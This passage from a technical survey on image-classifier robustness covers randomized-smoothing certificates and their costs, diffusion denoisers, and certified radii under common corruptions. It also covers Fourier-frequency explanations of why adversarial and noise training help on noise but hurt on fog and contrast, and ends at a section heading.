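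Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the top two shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The nearest tie is an even split. At the best order, about 1.46, the even split has a divergence of 0.777 from the original shares, and a perturbation can produce a divergence of at most $1.46\,\|\delta\|_2^2/0.5 = 2.92\,\|\delta\|_2^2$. A perturbation must therefore have a length of at least about 0.52 to cause a tie, which is slightly above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of 27.7 on CIFAR-10.

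In practice, the shares are estimates. Li and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image and took the pessimistic ends of 95% confidence intervals. If 90 of the 100 copies give the top answer, the true shares could be as close as 0.82 and 0.18, and the radius falls to about 0.37.

### The largest radius the votes can support

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the divergence with a direct search for the worst case. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier gives the right answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Among all classifiers with that share, they asked which one would do worst after the attacker shifts the image by $\delta$. It is a linear classifier whose flat boundary lies at right angles to $\delta$. After the shift, it is right on a share

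$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

of the copies, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, this radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$, compared with 0.52 from the Rényi bound. PixelDP, an earlier method by Lécuyer and colleagues that borrowed its mathematics from data privacy, gives only about 0.20.

With more than two classes, the radius is

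$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the top two classes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can do better from these shares alone. For any perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same shares would lose the vote.

If $\mu = 1-p$ is the error rate in noise, the two-class radius is $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is the half-space formula of Gilmer and colleagues. For an ordinary network, the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat, but for the smoothed classifier it gives a guaranteed minimum whatever the boundary's shape. For example, a perturbation of length 0.024 made the ordinary network classify the panda as an "indri". If that network misread only 0.1% of noisy copies of the image at $\sigma = 0.08$, the smoothed version would withstand every perturbation shorter than 0.247,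 because noise would rarely hit the error region and very few copies would vote for the wrong class.

Smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its answers, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. Any benefit from smoothing therefore comes from boundaries that aren't flat, where a majority vote over noisy copies of the input can override small bends and pockets. The certificate can also be much too cautious. Cohen and colleagues constructed a case in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

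### The price in accuracy and computation

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers with Gaussian augmentation and certified each image using 100,000 noisy copies, allowing a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the smoothed classifier classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

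| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 (clean) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy on clean images. The zeros are partly due to the sampling, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the confidence bound supports a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$, which is 0.46 in the first row. On ImageNet, the best network for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%.

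Larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the $\sigma$, which doubles its certified radius.

The guarantee also applies to only one norm, which for Gaussian noise is $\ell_2$. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 guarantees resistance to changes of only 0.012 in every pixel value, or about three brightness steps, while the customary budget is eight. Li and colleagues show that noise from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian, certifies perturbations in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The certified radius is $-\lambda\log(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, where $\lambda$ is the scale of the noise.

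### Stability training and the CIFAR-10 result

The radius grows with the base classifier's lead in the vote, so better accuracy in noise translates directly into a stronger certificate. To improve it, Li and colleagues used stability training, an existing method that adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \gamma\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

Here $x'$ is a noisy copy of $x$, $D$ measures how much the network's class probabilities differ between the two images, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The stability penalty trains the network to give a noisy image the same class probabilities as the clean one, whereas Gaussian augmentation trains it to label noisy images correctly. Li and colleagues report that stability training generally gave better certificates than Gaussian augmentation.

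Li and colleagues compared their method with that of Wong and colleagues, who compute, layer by layer, a bound on the effect of any perturbation and train the network to improve that bound. The stronger version of that method uses a cascade of networks, each handling the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The table reproduces the CIFAR-10 results from Li and colleagues' paper.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
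|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| Stability training with noise at test time | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Two of the printed figures need correcting or explaining. The paper gives the radius as 36.00, although it scales pixel values from 0 to 1. The rival method's own paper, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), gives it as 36/255, or about 0.141. This is less than a third of the usual $\ell_2$ budget, so the 65.6% result is for quite small attacks. The cascade's clean accuracy of 68.8% looks like a misprint for 58.8%, since that 2018 paper reports a clean error of about 41.2% for its best cascades. If so, the noise-based method leads by almost 22 points on clean images rather than 12.

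On MNIST, the cascade had a certified accuracy of 74.6% at a radius of 1.58, compared with 69.0% for stability training with noise. However, the cascade's clean accuracy was lower, at 81.4% compared with 98.9%.

Li and colleagues also attacked their own system, averaging the gradient over many draws of noise so that the randomness would not hide it. Compared with TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training, their system did slightly worse against small perturbations and better against large ones. This comparison is less reliable than the certificates, because a better attack could change it. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of Li and colleagues' paper, one reviewer still had concerns about the comparison after the authors' reply.

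### Why the noise has to stay at test time

The guarantee covers only the vote, not the base classifier on its own. When Li and colleagues set $\sigma$ to zero at test time, the network was vulnerable, which is consistent with their caution about using stability training alone. They also point to an earlier defence by Zantedeschi and colleagues that relied on Gaussian noise during training. Carlini and Wagner later showed that this defence was ineffective.

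Cohen and colleagues draw the same distinction between smoothing and earlier research by Fawzi, Gilmer and their co-authors, who looked for a relation between a network's robustness to noise and the same network's robustness to attack. Smoothing uses one classifier's robustness to noise to build a second classifier that resists attacks. The theorem proves that the first classifier's robustness to noise implies the second's robustness to attack. Laugros and colleagues found that training on natural noise gave no protection against attacks, but this does not contradict the theorem, because they tested their networks without a vote over noisy copies.

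Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, tried to remove the need for noise at test time by training a single network to behave like the average of an existing network over noisy inputs. They relied on an old result that training with weak Gaussian noise and a squared-error loss is nearly equivalent to penalizing large gradients. They retrained the existing network for one pass through the data to keep its outputs close to the original ones while making its gradients smaller. On ImageNet, the retrained network classified an image in 0.011 seconds on a graphics processor, against 0.093 for the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues, and had slightly better top-5 accuracy on clean images (86.1% against 85.3%).

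Campbell and colleagues' theorem applies to the exact average over Gaussian noise. The retrained network only approximates that average, so the certificate they claim for it is weaker than one from an actual vote. Still, the experiment suggests that training can build some of the effect of smoothing into an ordinary network if it targets the gradient directly.

### Adversarially trained networks under heavy noise

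If adversarial robustness brought general robustness to Gaussian noise, an adversarially trained network should make a good base classifier. Nandy, Saha and colleagues tested this in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021), using CIFAR-10 and noise of $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Training of the base classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
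|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 62.1% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 7.7% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 13.8% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 30.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial and Gaussian (SmoothAdv) | 57.6% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 27.5% |

The network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks did little better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The one trained on $\ell_2$ attacks got fewer than half as many images right as the noise-trained network. But when it was right, its predictions were very stable, and at a radius of 1.5 it had the higher certified accuracy. Noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ is very heavy, so these results don't rule out that adversarial training helps against mild noise.

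Part of the weakness arises because many networks rescale their internal values using averages recorded during training, and heavy noise shifts those values. Nandy and colleagues recomputed the averages on noisy images, without retraining the network, and also chose a suitable noise level for each test image. Choosing the noise level alone brought the $\ell_2$-trained network to 28.5% at a radius of 1.0. Recomputing the averages as well raised this to 42.8%, compared with 36.0% for the noise-trained network with its noise level chosen the same way. Thus $\ell_2$ adversarial training seems to give a network much of what it needs for heavy noise, but badly scaled internal values prevent the network from using it.

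The higher figures need a caveat because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes the same $\sigma$ for every input. If the system picks $\sigma$ separately for each image, an attacker might be able to influence the choice, so the certificate needs a further argument to be as strong as the original.

SmoothAdv, a method by Salman and colleagues, combines noise training and adversarial training by computing attacks against the smoothed classifier. Its certified accuracy was 4.5 points lower than that of Gaussian augmentation at radius 0, but nearly twice as high at radius 1.0. The combination beat either kind of training alone at every radius from 0.5 upwards, so the two evidently contribute different things.

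### Denoisers and recent results

Retraining a large network on noise takes a lot of computation and makes the network less accurate on clean images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids retraining by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined.

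Carlini and colleagues then used diffusion models as the denoisers in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise from a random image step by step, so it has already learned to denoise at many noise strengths. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the procedure. The system adds Gaussian noise to the image, scales the result to match the step of the diffusion model that expects that much noise, removes the noise and classifies what is left. The matching step is the one whose constant $\alpha_t$ satisfies

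$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives $\alpha_t = 0.8$, so the noisy image is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89. Running the diffusion model through all its remaining steps is slow, so some systems remove the noise in a single step, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion denoisers as state of the art and builds on them to try to avoid using a single noise level for all images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation that diffusion methods need. However, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still certifies robustness only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate images.

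Some of the highest recent figures are for the $\ell_1$ norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The method calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear version of the network instead of sampling many noisy copies of the image. Unlike certificates based on sampling, its figures therefore depend on how well the linear version matches the real network. They also aren't comparable with $\ell_2$ results. An $\ell_1$ change of 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is only a quarter of a brightness step per pixel value.

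The same comparison shows how much the certificate depends on noise robustness. The best earlier method certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 when its base classifier had been trained on noise, and 10.2%, about the level of chance, when it had not. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) states more generally that certified robustness increases with the consistency of the base classifier's answers under Gaussian noise.

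### Certified classifiers in fog and frost

The certificate directly covers very few natural degradations because most are too large. For example, brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 changes it by nearly nine times the radius of 0.64 in the worked example.

A smoothed classifier should still handle extra Gaussian noise well, even far outside its certified radius. If a photograph already has noise of strength 0.1 and the system adds noise of strength 0.5, the total strength is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2}$, or about 0.51, so the base classifier receives almost the same kind of image as before. This argument does not apply to fog, which does not combine with the added noise in this way.

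In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured this by certifying smoothed classifiers on corrupted test images. They sorted the 15 standard corruptions by spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for broad changes across the image. They measured the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The base classifiers below were trained with Gaussian augmentation.

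| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High frequency (three kinds of noise, pixelation, JPEG compression) | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Middle (four kinds of blur, elastic distortion) | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low frequency (brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow) | 0.301 | 0.155 |

On CIFAR-10, the average radius fell by 6% for the high-frequency group and 35% for the low-frequency group. On ImageNet, it fell by 36% and 74%, respectively. Adversarial robustness obtained with Gaussian noise therefore shrinks considerably when the weather changes, even though the attacker is no stronger.

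Sun and colleagues confirmed the pattern by adding single waves of a chosen frequency, all with an $\ell_2$ length of 4, to CIFAR-10 images. For three training methods, including SmoothAdv, the average certified radius stayed below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies but was large at high frequencies. They attribute this to the Gaussian noise used in training, which has equal power at all frequencies, while photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. Relative to the image, the noise therefore mostly disturbs fine detail, and training includes little low-frequency distortion.

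They argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too hard, because networks trained for robustness but without certificates keep high accuracy on all three groups. This comparison shows that the images remain recognizable, but it mixes accuracy with certified radius, which can shrink even when the prediction stays correct.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues proposed FourierMix, which alters all frequencies of the training images in similar proportion, and combined it with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. The combination raised the average radius on low-frequency corruptions to 0.384 on CIFAR-10 and 0.239 on ImageNet. The radius on clean images also rose, to 0.535 and 0.750, so the relative loss shrank only a little. On ImageNet, the classifier kept 32% of its clean radius under low-frequency corruptions, up from 26%.

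## Which kinds of natural noise improve and which get worse

Adversarial training helps a network recognize grainy photographs but makes it worse at recognizing foggy ones. Gilmer and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10-C. Their 15 corruption types include two of the benchmark's extra types, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, but not Gaussian noise or frost. The accuracies below are averages over the five severities, and the Gaussian augmentation used noise of up to $\sigma = 0.1$.

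| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Change | Gaussian augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 | 79.6% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 | 91.8% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | +19.0 | 91.1% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 | 81.5% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | +11.3 | 89.0% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 | 90.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 | 74.2% |
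| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | +2.9 | 77.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 | 71.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 | 87.3% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 | 80.0% |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 81.8% | −3.0 | 82.2% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 | 91.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 | 58.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 | 71.5% |
| Mean | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 | 81.2% |

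Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight types and lowered it on seven. Laugros and colleagues found a similar split, but here the gains were larger than the losses. Compared with adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy more on noise and lowered it more on contrast. It improved accuracy on only one of the five blurs, glass blur. With training noise of up to $\sigma = 0.4$, accuracy on contrast fell to 41.5% and mean accuracy fell to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's mean.

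The damage grows with severity. In the lightest fog, the adversarially trained network scored 86.8%, about the same as on clean images. In the heaviest, it scored 44.2%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network. When contrast was reduced the most, the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained one scored 55.3%, and the noise-trained one scored 19.4%.

Lower clean accuracy accounts for most of the smaller losses. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report nearly identical corruption scores for their adversarially trained network and a clean accuracy of 87.3%. An ordinary network gets about 95% or 96% on clean images. The adversarially trained network therefore starts eight or nine points behind, and the gap widens only on fog and contrast.

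Even the loss on contrast is uncertain. Yin and colleagues' ordinary network scored 82.3% on contrast, ten points below the one in the table, although both have the same design. Compared with that network, adversarial training lowers accuracy on contrast by five points. The loss on fog is about 17 points in both papers, and Gaussian augmentation greatly lowers accuracy on contrast in both.

The training budget also matters. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that $\ell_2$ adversarial training improved performance across the broad types of corruption, although it still got worse on fog and contrast.

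### Images as sums of waves

Yin and colleagues, who include Gilmer, proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is low for broad patterns and high for fine detail. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. For one colour channel of $N$ by $N$ pixels, the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave:

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}.$$

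Here $x(m,n)$ is a pixel value, and $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of times the wave repeats down and across the image. The size of the complex number $F(u,v)$ is the wave's amplitude, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the crests fall. The squared amplitudes add up to the squared $\ell_2$ length of the image, apart from a constant factor, so we can ask how the energy of a perturbation of a given length is divided among the frequencies.

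Yin and colleagues measured the frequencies of a corruption by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so more of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Many blurs mostly affect high frequencies because they remove fine detail. Fog mostly affects low frequencies because it changes broad areas. Lowering the contrast shrinks every pixel's difference from the average by the same factor, so the change is a faint copy of the picture, with most of its energy at low frequencies.

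They hypothesize that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. The network would then handle corruptions that damage fine detail well, but it would have less other information to use when a corruption damages the broad patterns.

Noise training might do this because it barely exposes a network to disturbances in broad patterns, which the low frequencies carry. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and the lowest nine form a 3 by 3 block at the centre of the spectrum. Less than 1% of white noise's energy falls in that block.

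### Testing the explanation one frequency at a time

A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a network is to each frequency. To make one, Yin and colleagues scaled a single wave to a fixed $\ell_2$ length, added it to or subtracted it from each colour channel of the test images, and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for every wave and plotted the error rates as a grid with the lowest frequencies in the middle. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 test images and waves with an $\ell_2$ length of 4.

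The ordinary network did badly at every frequency except the lowest ones. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies and somewhat increased them at the lowest. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, in a comparison between an ordinary network and a noise-trained one.

They then used random noise limited to a band of frequencies. When the noise filled only the central 3 by 3 block of frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better. The noise always had length 8, so its size cannot explain the reversal.

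In the most persuasive test, Yin and colleagues put a low-pass or high-pass filter in front of a network, so that it saw mainly low or mainly high frequencies. They used neither noise nor attacks in training. These are some of the ImageNet results.

| Test images | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
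| Glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |

The low-pass filter reproduced the side effects of adversarial training, and the high-pass filter reversed them. So a preference for some frequencies is enough to cause the trade-off, at least in these networks. The reversal was less complete on CIFAR-10, where the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, most of all on high-frequency ones.

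Finally, they compared six CIFAR-10 networks: an ordinary one, the two with low-pass and high-pass filters, and three trained with Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and AutoAugment (a mixture of image transformations). For each corruption $C$, they measured the share of high-frequency energy,

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

where $X$ is the clean image and $H$ keeps the 27 by 27 block of highest frequencies. White noise scores about 0.71 on this measure. They plotted this share against the change in accuracy relative to the ordinary network. For Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter, accuracy tended to rise more as the share increased, and it fell on low-frequency corruptions. For the high-pass filter, the relation ran the other way.

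Adversarial attacks only partly fit this pattern. Against the ordinary network, PGD perturbations spread over all frequencies, much as white noise does. This may be why adversarial training has side effects like those of noise training. Against the adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted to low frequencies. An attacker can evidently use whatever frequencies the network still depends on. Yin and colleagues conclude that removing high frequencies, such as by JPEG compression, is not a sound defence, because the ordinary network is fragile at nearly every frequency.

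### Noise with the frequencies of fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues built "fog noise" to test this. They measured the typical strength of the fog corruption at each frequency and generated random noise with the same strengths:

$$\sum_{i,j} \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of length 1 and $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches the strength of fog along that wave.

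Training on fog noise made the network less accurate on fog at every severity. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. The training did make the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, but that robustness did not carry over to fog.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because much of the content of photographs is at low frequencies. In a separate experiment with filtered ImageNet images, accuracy dropped much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. A network that learns to rely less on low frequencies may therefore lose information it needs to classify images in fog.

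Another likely reason is that fog noise matches real fog only in the average strength of each wave. Its phases are random, so it lacks fog's particular shapes, and it doesn't wash out the contrast of the underlying picture. Two corruptions can have the same spectrum and still require a network to ignore different things. The frequency account therefore works better for noise and blur than for fog, and Yin and colleagues also say the connection is strongest at high frequencies.

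### Whether the trade-off is necessary

AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of transformations to the training images. Its designers chose the mixture to maximize clean accuracy, not robustness. Yin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C after removing its brightness and contrast operations, because that benchmark includes both.

| Training | Clean | Mean on corruptions | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise | Pixelation |
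|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 77.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 93.7% | 82.9% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 81.0% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 86.1% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% | 70.7% |

AutoAugment improved every corruption except pixelation. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of disturbances in training. A network that trains on one kind of disturbance can learn to ignore the frequencies involved, but this shortcut fails when the disturbances keep changing. However, the gain on contrast may come partly from direct training, because AutoAugment's other operations include histogram equalization, which also alters contrast.

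AutoAugment's advantage is even larger by mean corruption error. Here the reference is the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, and its score is set at 100. AutoAugment scored 64, Gaussian augmentation 98 and adversarial training 108. Adversarial training scores worse than the ordinary network, despite its higher mean accuracy, because the ordinary network makes so few errors in fog that an increase in the error rate from 10% to 27% counts as nearly tripling it.

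Another experiment also suggests that variety matters. Yin and colleagues trained each network on all the corruptions but one, at the same severity, and tested it on the one left out. For the 13 types they could test this way, accuracy was higher than the ordinary network's on all but brightness. It rose from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast and stayed about level on fog. Laugros and colleagues saw much smaller gains in a similar test, probably because they had removed overlapping perturbations. Yin and colleagues had not, so their network tested on shot noise had trained on impulse and speckle noise.

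These results show that a network can become more accurate on noisy images without becoming less accurate on foggy ones. Yin and colleagues did not test AutoAugment against attacks, so their results don't show whether a network can resist attacks without losing accuracy on fog. The heat map for AutoAugment also includes some frequencies where the ordinary network does better.

The trade-off supports the view that adversarial training replaces one set of superficial cues with another and does not make a network robust in general. Classifiers learn any cue that predicts the label in their training data, including cues that people can't see. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures with only their high frequencies left, which look almost blank to a person, and it still got about 50% right. Such cues stop working when conditions change, whether the change is fog or an adversarial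 perturbation, which is the worst change an attacker can find within a size limit. On this view, researchers who test only small perturbations will miss the new weaknesses, so they should test many kinds of change. They should also expect attackers to find errors as long as ordinary changes cause errors.

The fog results fit this argument well, but "exchanged" understates the benefit of adversarial training, which also brought large gains on noise and glass blur. Both this argument and the account of robust features predict a mixture of gains and losses, so the argument does not support independence.

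### A low-frequency preference without the harm

*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) changed the frequency preference directly, by adding a penalty to adversarial training that steers the network towards chosen frequencies. Steering the network towards high frequencies lowered accuracy on impulse and Gaussian noise and raised it on fog and contrast corruptions, as Yin and colleagues would expect. An FGSM-trained network steered towards low frequencies beat a PGD-trained one in 37 of 38 corruption tests. The paper speculates that PGD training makes a network depend on a small set of low-frequency features, which common corruptions easily disrupt.

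Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found stronger evidence that a low-frequency preference is not harmful by itself. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, applied the Fourier transform, and calculated the share of power $P_k$ at each distance $k$ from the lowest frequency. To make a network rely on low frequencies, they penalized its sensitivity to the rest:

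$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k.$$

Another version of the penalty encouraged the network to use all frequencies. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on 25 ImageNet classes and tested at severity level 2.

| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Low frequencies ($\lambda = 1$) | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
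| All frequencies ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 84.8% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 81.8% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

The network with the low-frequency penalty did slightly better than the ordinary one on fog and contrast, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell sharply on both. Adversarial training must therefore do more than shift a network towards low frequencies. It may also make the network rely on too few of them, as the 2022 paper suggests. The good results from using all frequencies are consistent with both that explanation and the case for varied training.

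Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, searched for the smallest set of frequencies that a trained network needs to keep its performance. Adversarial training shifted this set towards low frequencies, but unevenly across directions in the image. Training on rotated images shifted it towards high frequencies, so not all data augmentation produces a preference for low frequencies.

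A preference for low frequencies also explains little of the resistance to attacks. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them harder to attack. Across these networks and their controls, adversarial robustness correlated with reliance on the lowest frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.87) and even more strongly with reliance on a middle band (0.98).

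Shao and colleagues tested whether the frequency preference caused the robustness by training new networks on images with the phases scrambled outside a chosen band. A preference for low frequencies gave only modest protection, even though the preference was much stronger than in the brain-guided networks. A preference for the middle band made the networks easier to attack. They conclude that the frequency preference is mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust.

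Frequency therefore explains the side effects of adversarial training better than its main effect, adversarial robustness. Even for corruptions, it may be only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues cite large-scale tests by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) in which several explanations of robustness based on a network's biases did not hold up.

### Vision transformers

Yin and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and let every patch influence every other, can rely on different frequencies.

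In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing width. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% as the filter let through more detail, then fell to zero once that detail included the higher frequencies that carried the attack. For transformers, the decline began at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work mainly through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks and through low and middle ones in transformers.

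Other measurements only partly agree. Krishnamachari and colleagues found an ImageNet transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared attacks on an ordinary transformer, an adversarially trained one, and a classifier built on a diffusion model, and found that the ordinary transformer relied on middle frequencies more than the other two did. Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that ordinary networks rely mostly on high frequencies for CIFAR-10 images but on low ones for photographs of house numbers. The shift from high to low frequencies that Yin and colleagues describe therefore does not hold in general, and adversarial training may have different side effects depending on which frequencies a network relied on beforehand.

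Training transformers on natural noise doesn't always produce the trade-off either. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained transformer on 10,000 blurred or noisy images. They call this adversarial, but it involves no attacks. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% and barely changed accuracy on noisy or clean images. Training on noise also barely changed accuracy on blurred images. Such brief fine-tuning may change a network too little to reduce its accuracy on other kinds of images.

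*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, without labels. Adding Gaussian noise to one random square of each training image raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy on fog and contrast also rose, by almost two points each, whereas adding Gaussian noise to whole images had lowered both in the convolutional networks. Because part of each image stays clean, the network may still learn to use some fine detail.

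They combined the noisy squares with a schedule that uses small, low-detail images for the first three-quarters of training. On its own, this schedule improved accuracy on fog and contrast but reduced it on noise. The combination beat standard training on 16 of 19 corruption types, raising accuracy from 32.1% to 57.5% on Gaussian noise, from 51.5% to 56.1% on contrast and from 47.1% to 47.9% on fog. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On the full ImageNet with a larger transformer, the combination only matched standard training, with 56.7% error on corrupted images compared with 56.5%, but it took much less computation.

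## How the strength of adversarial training and the choice of models change the result

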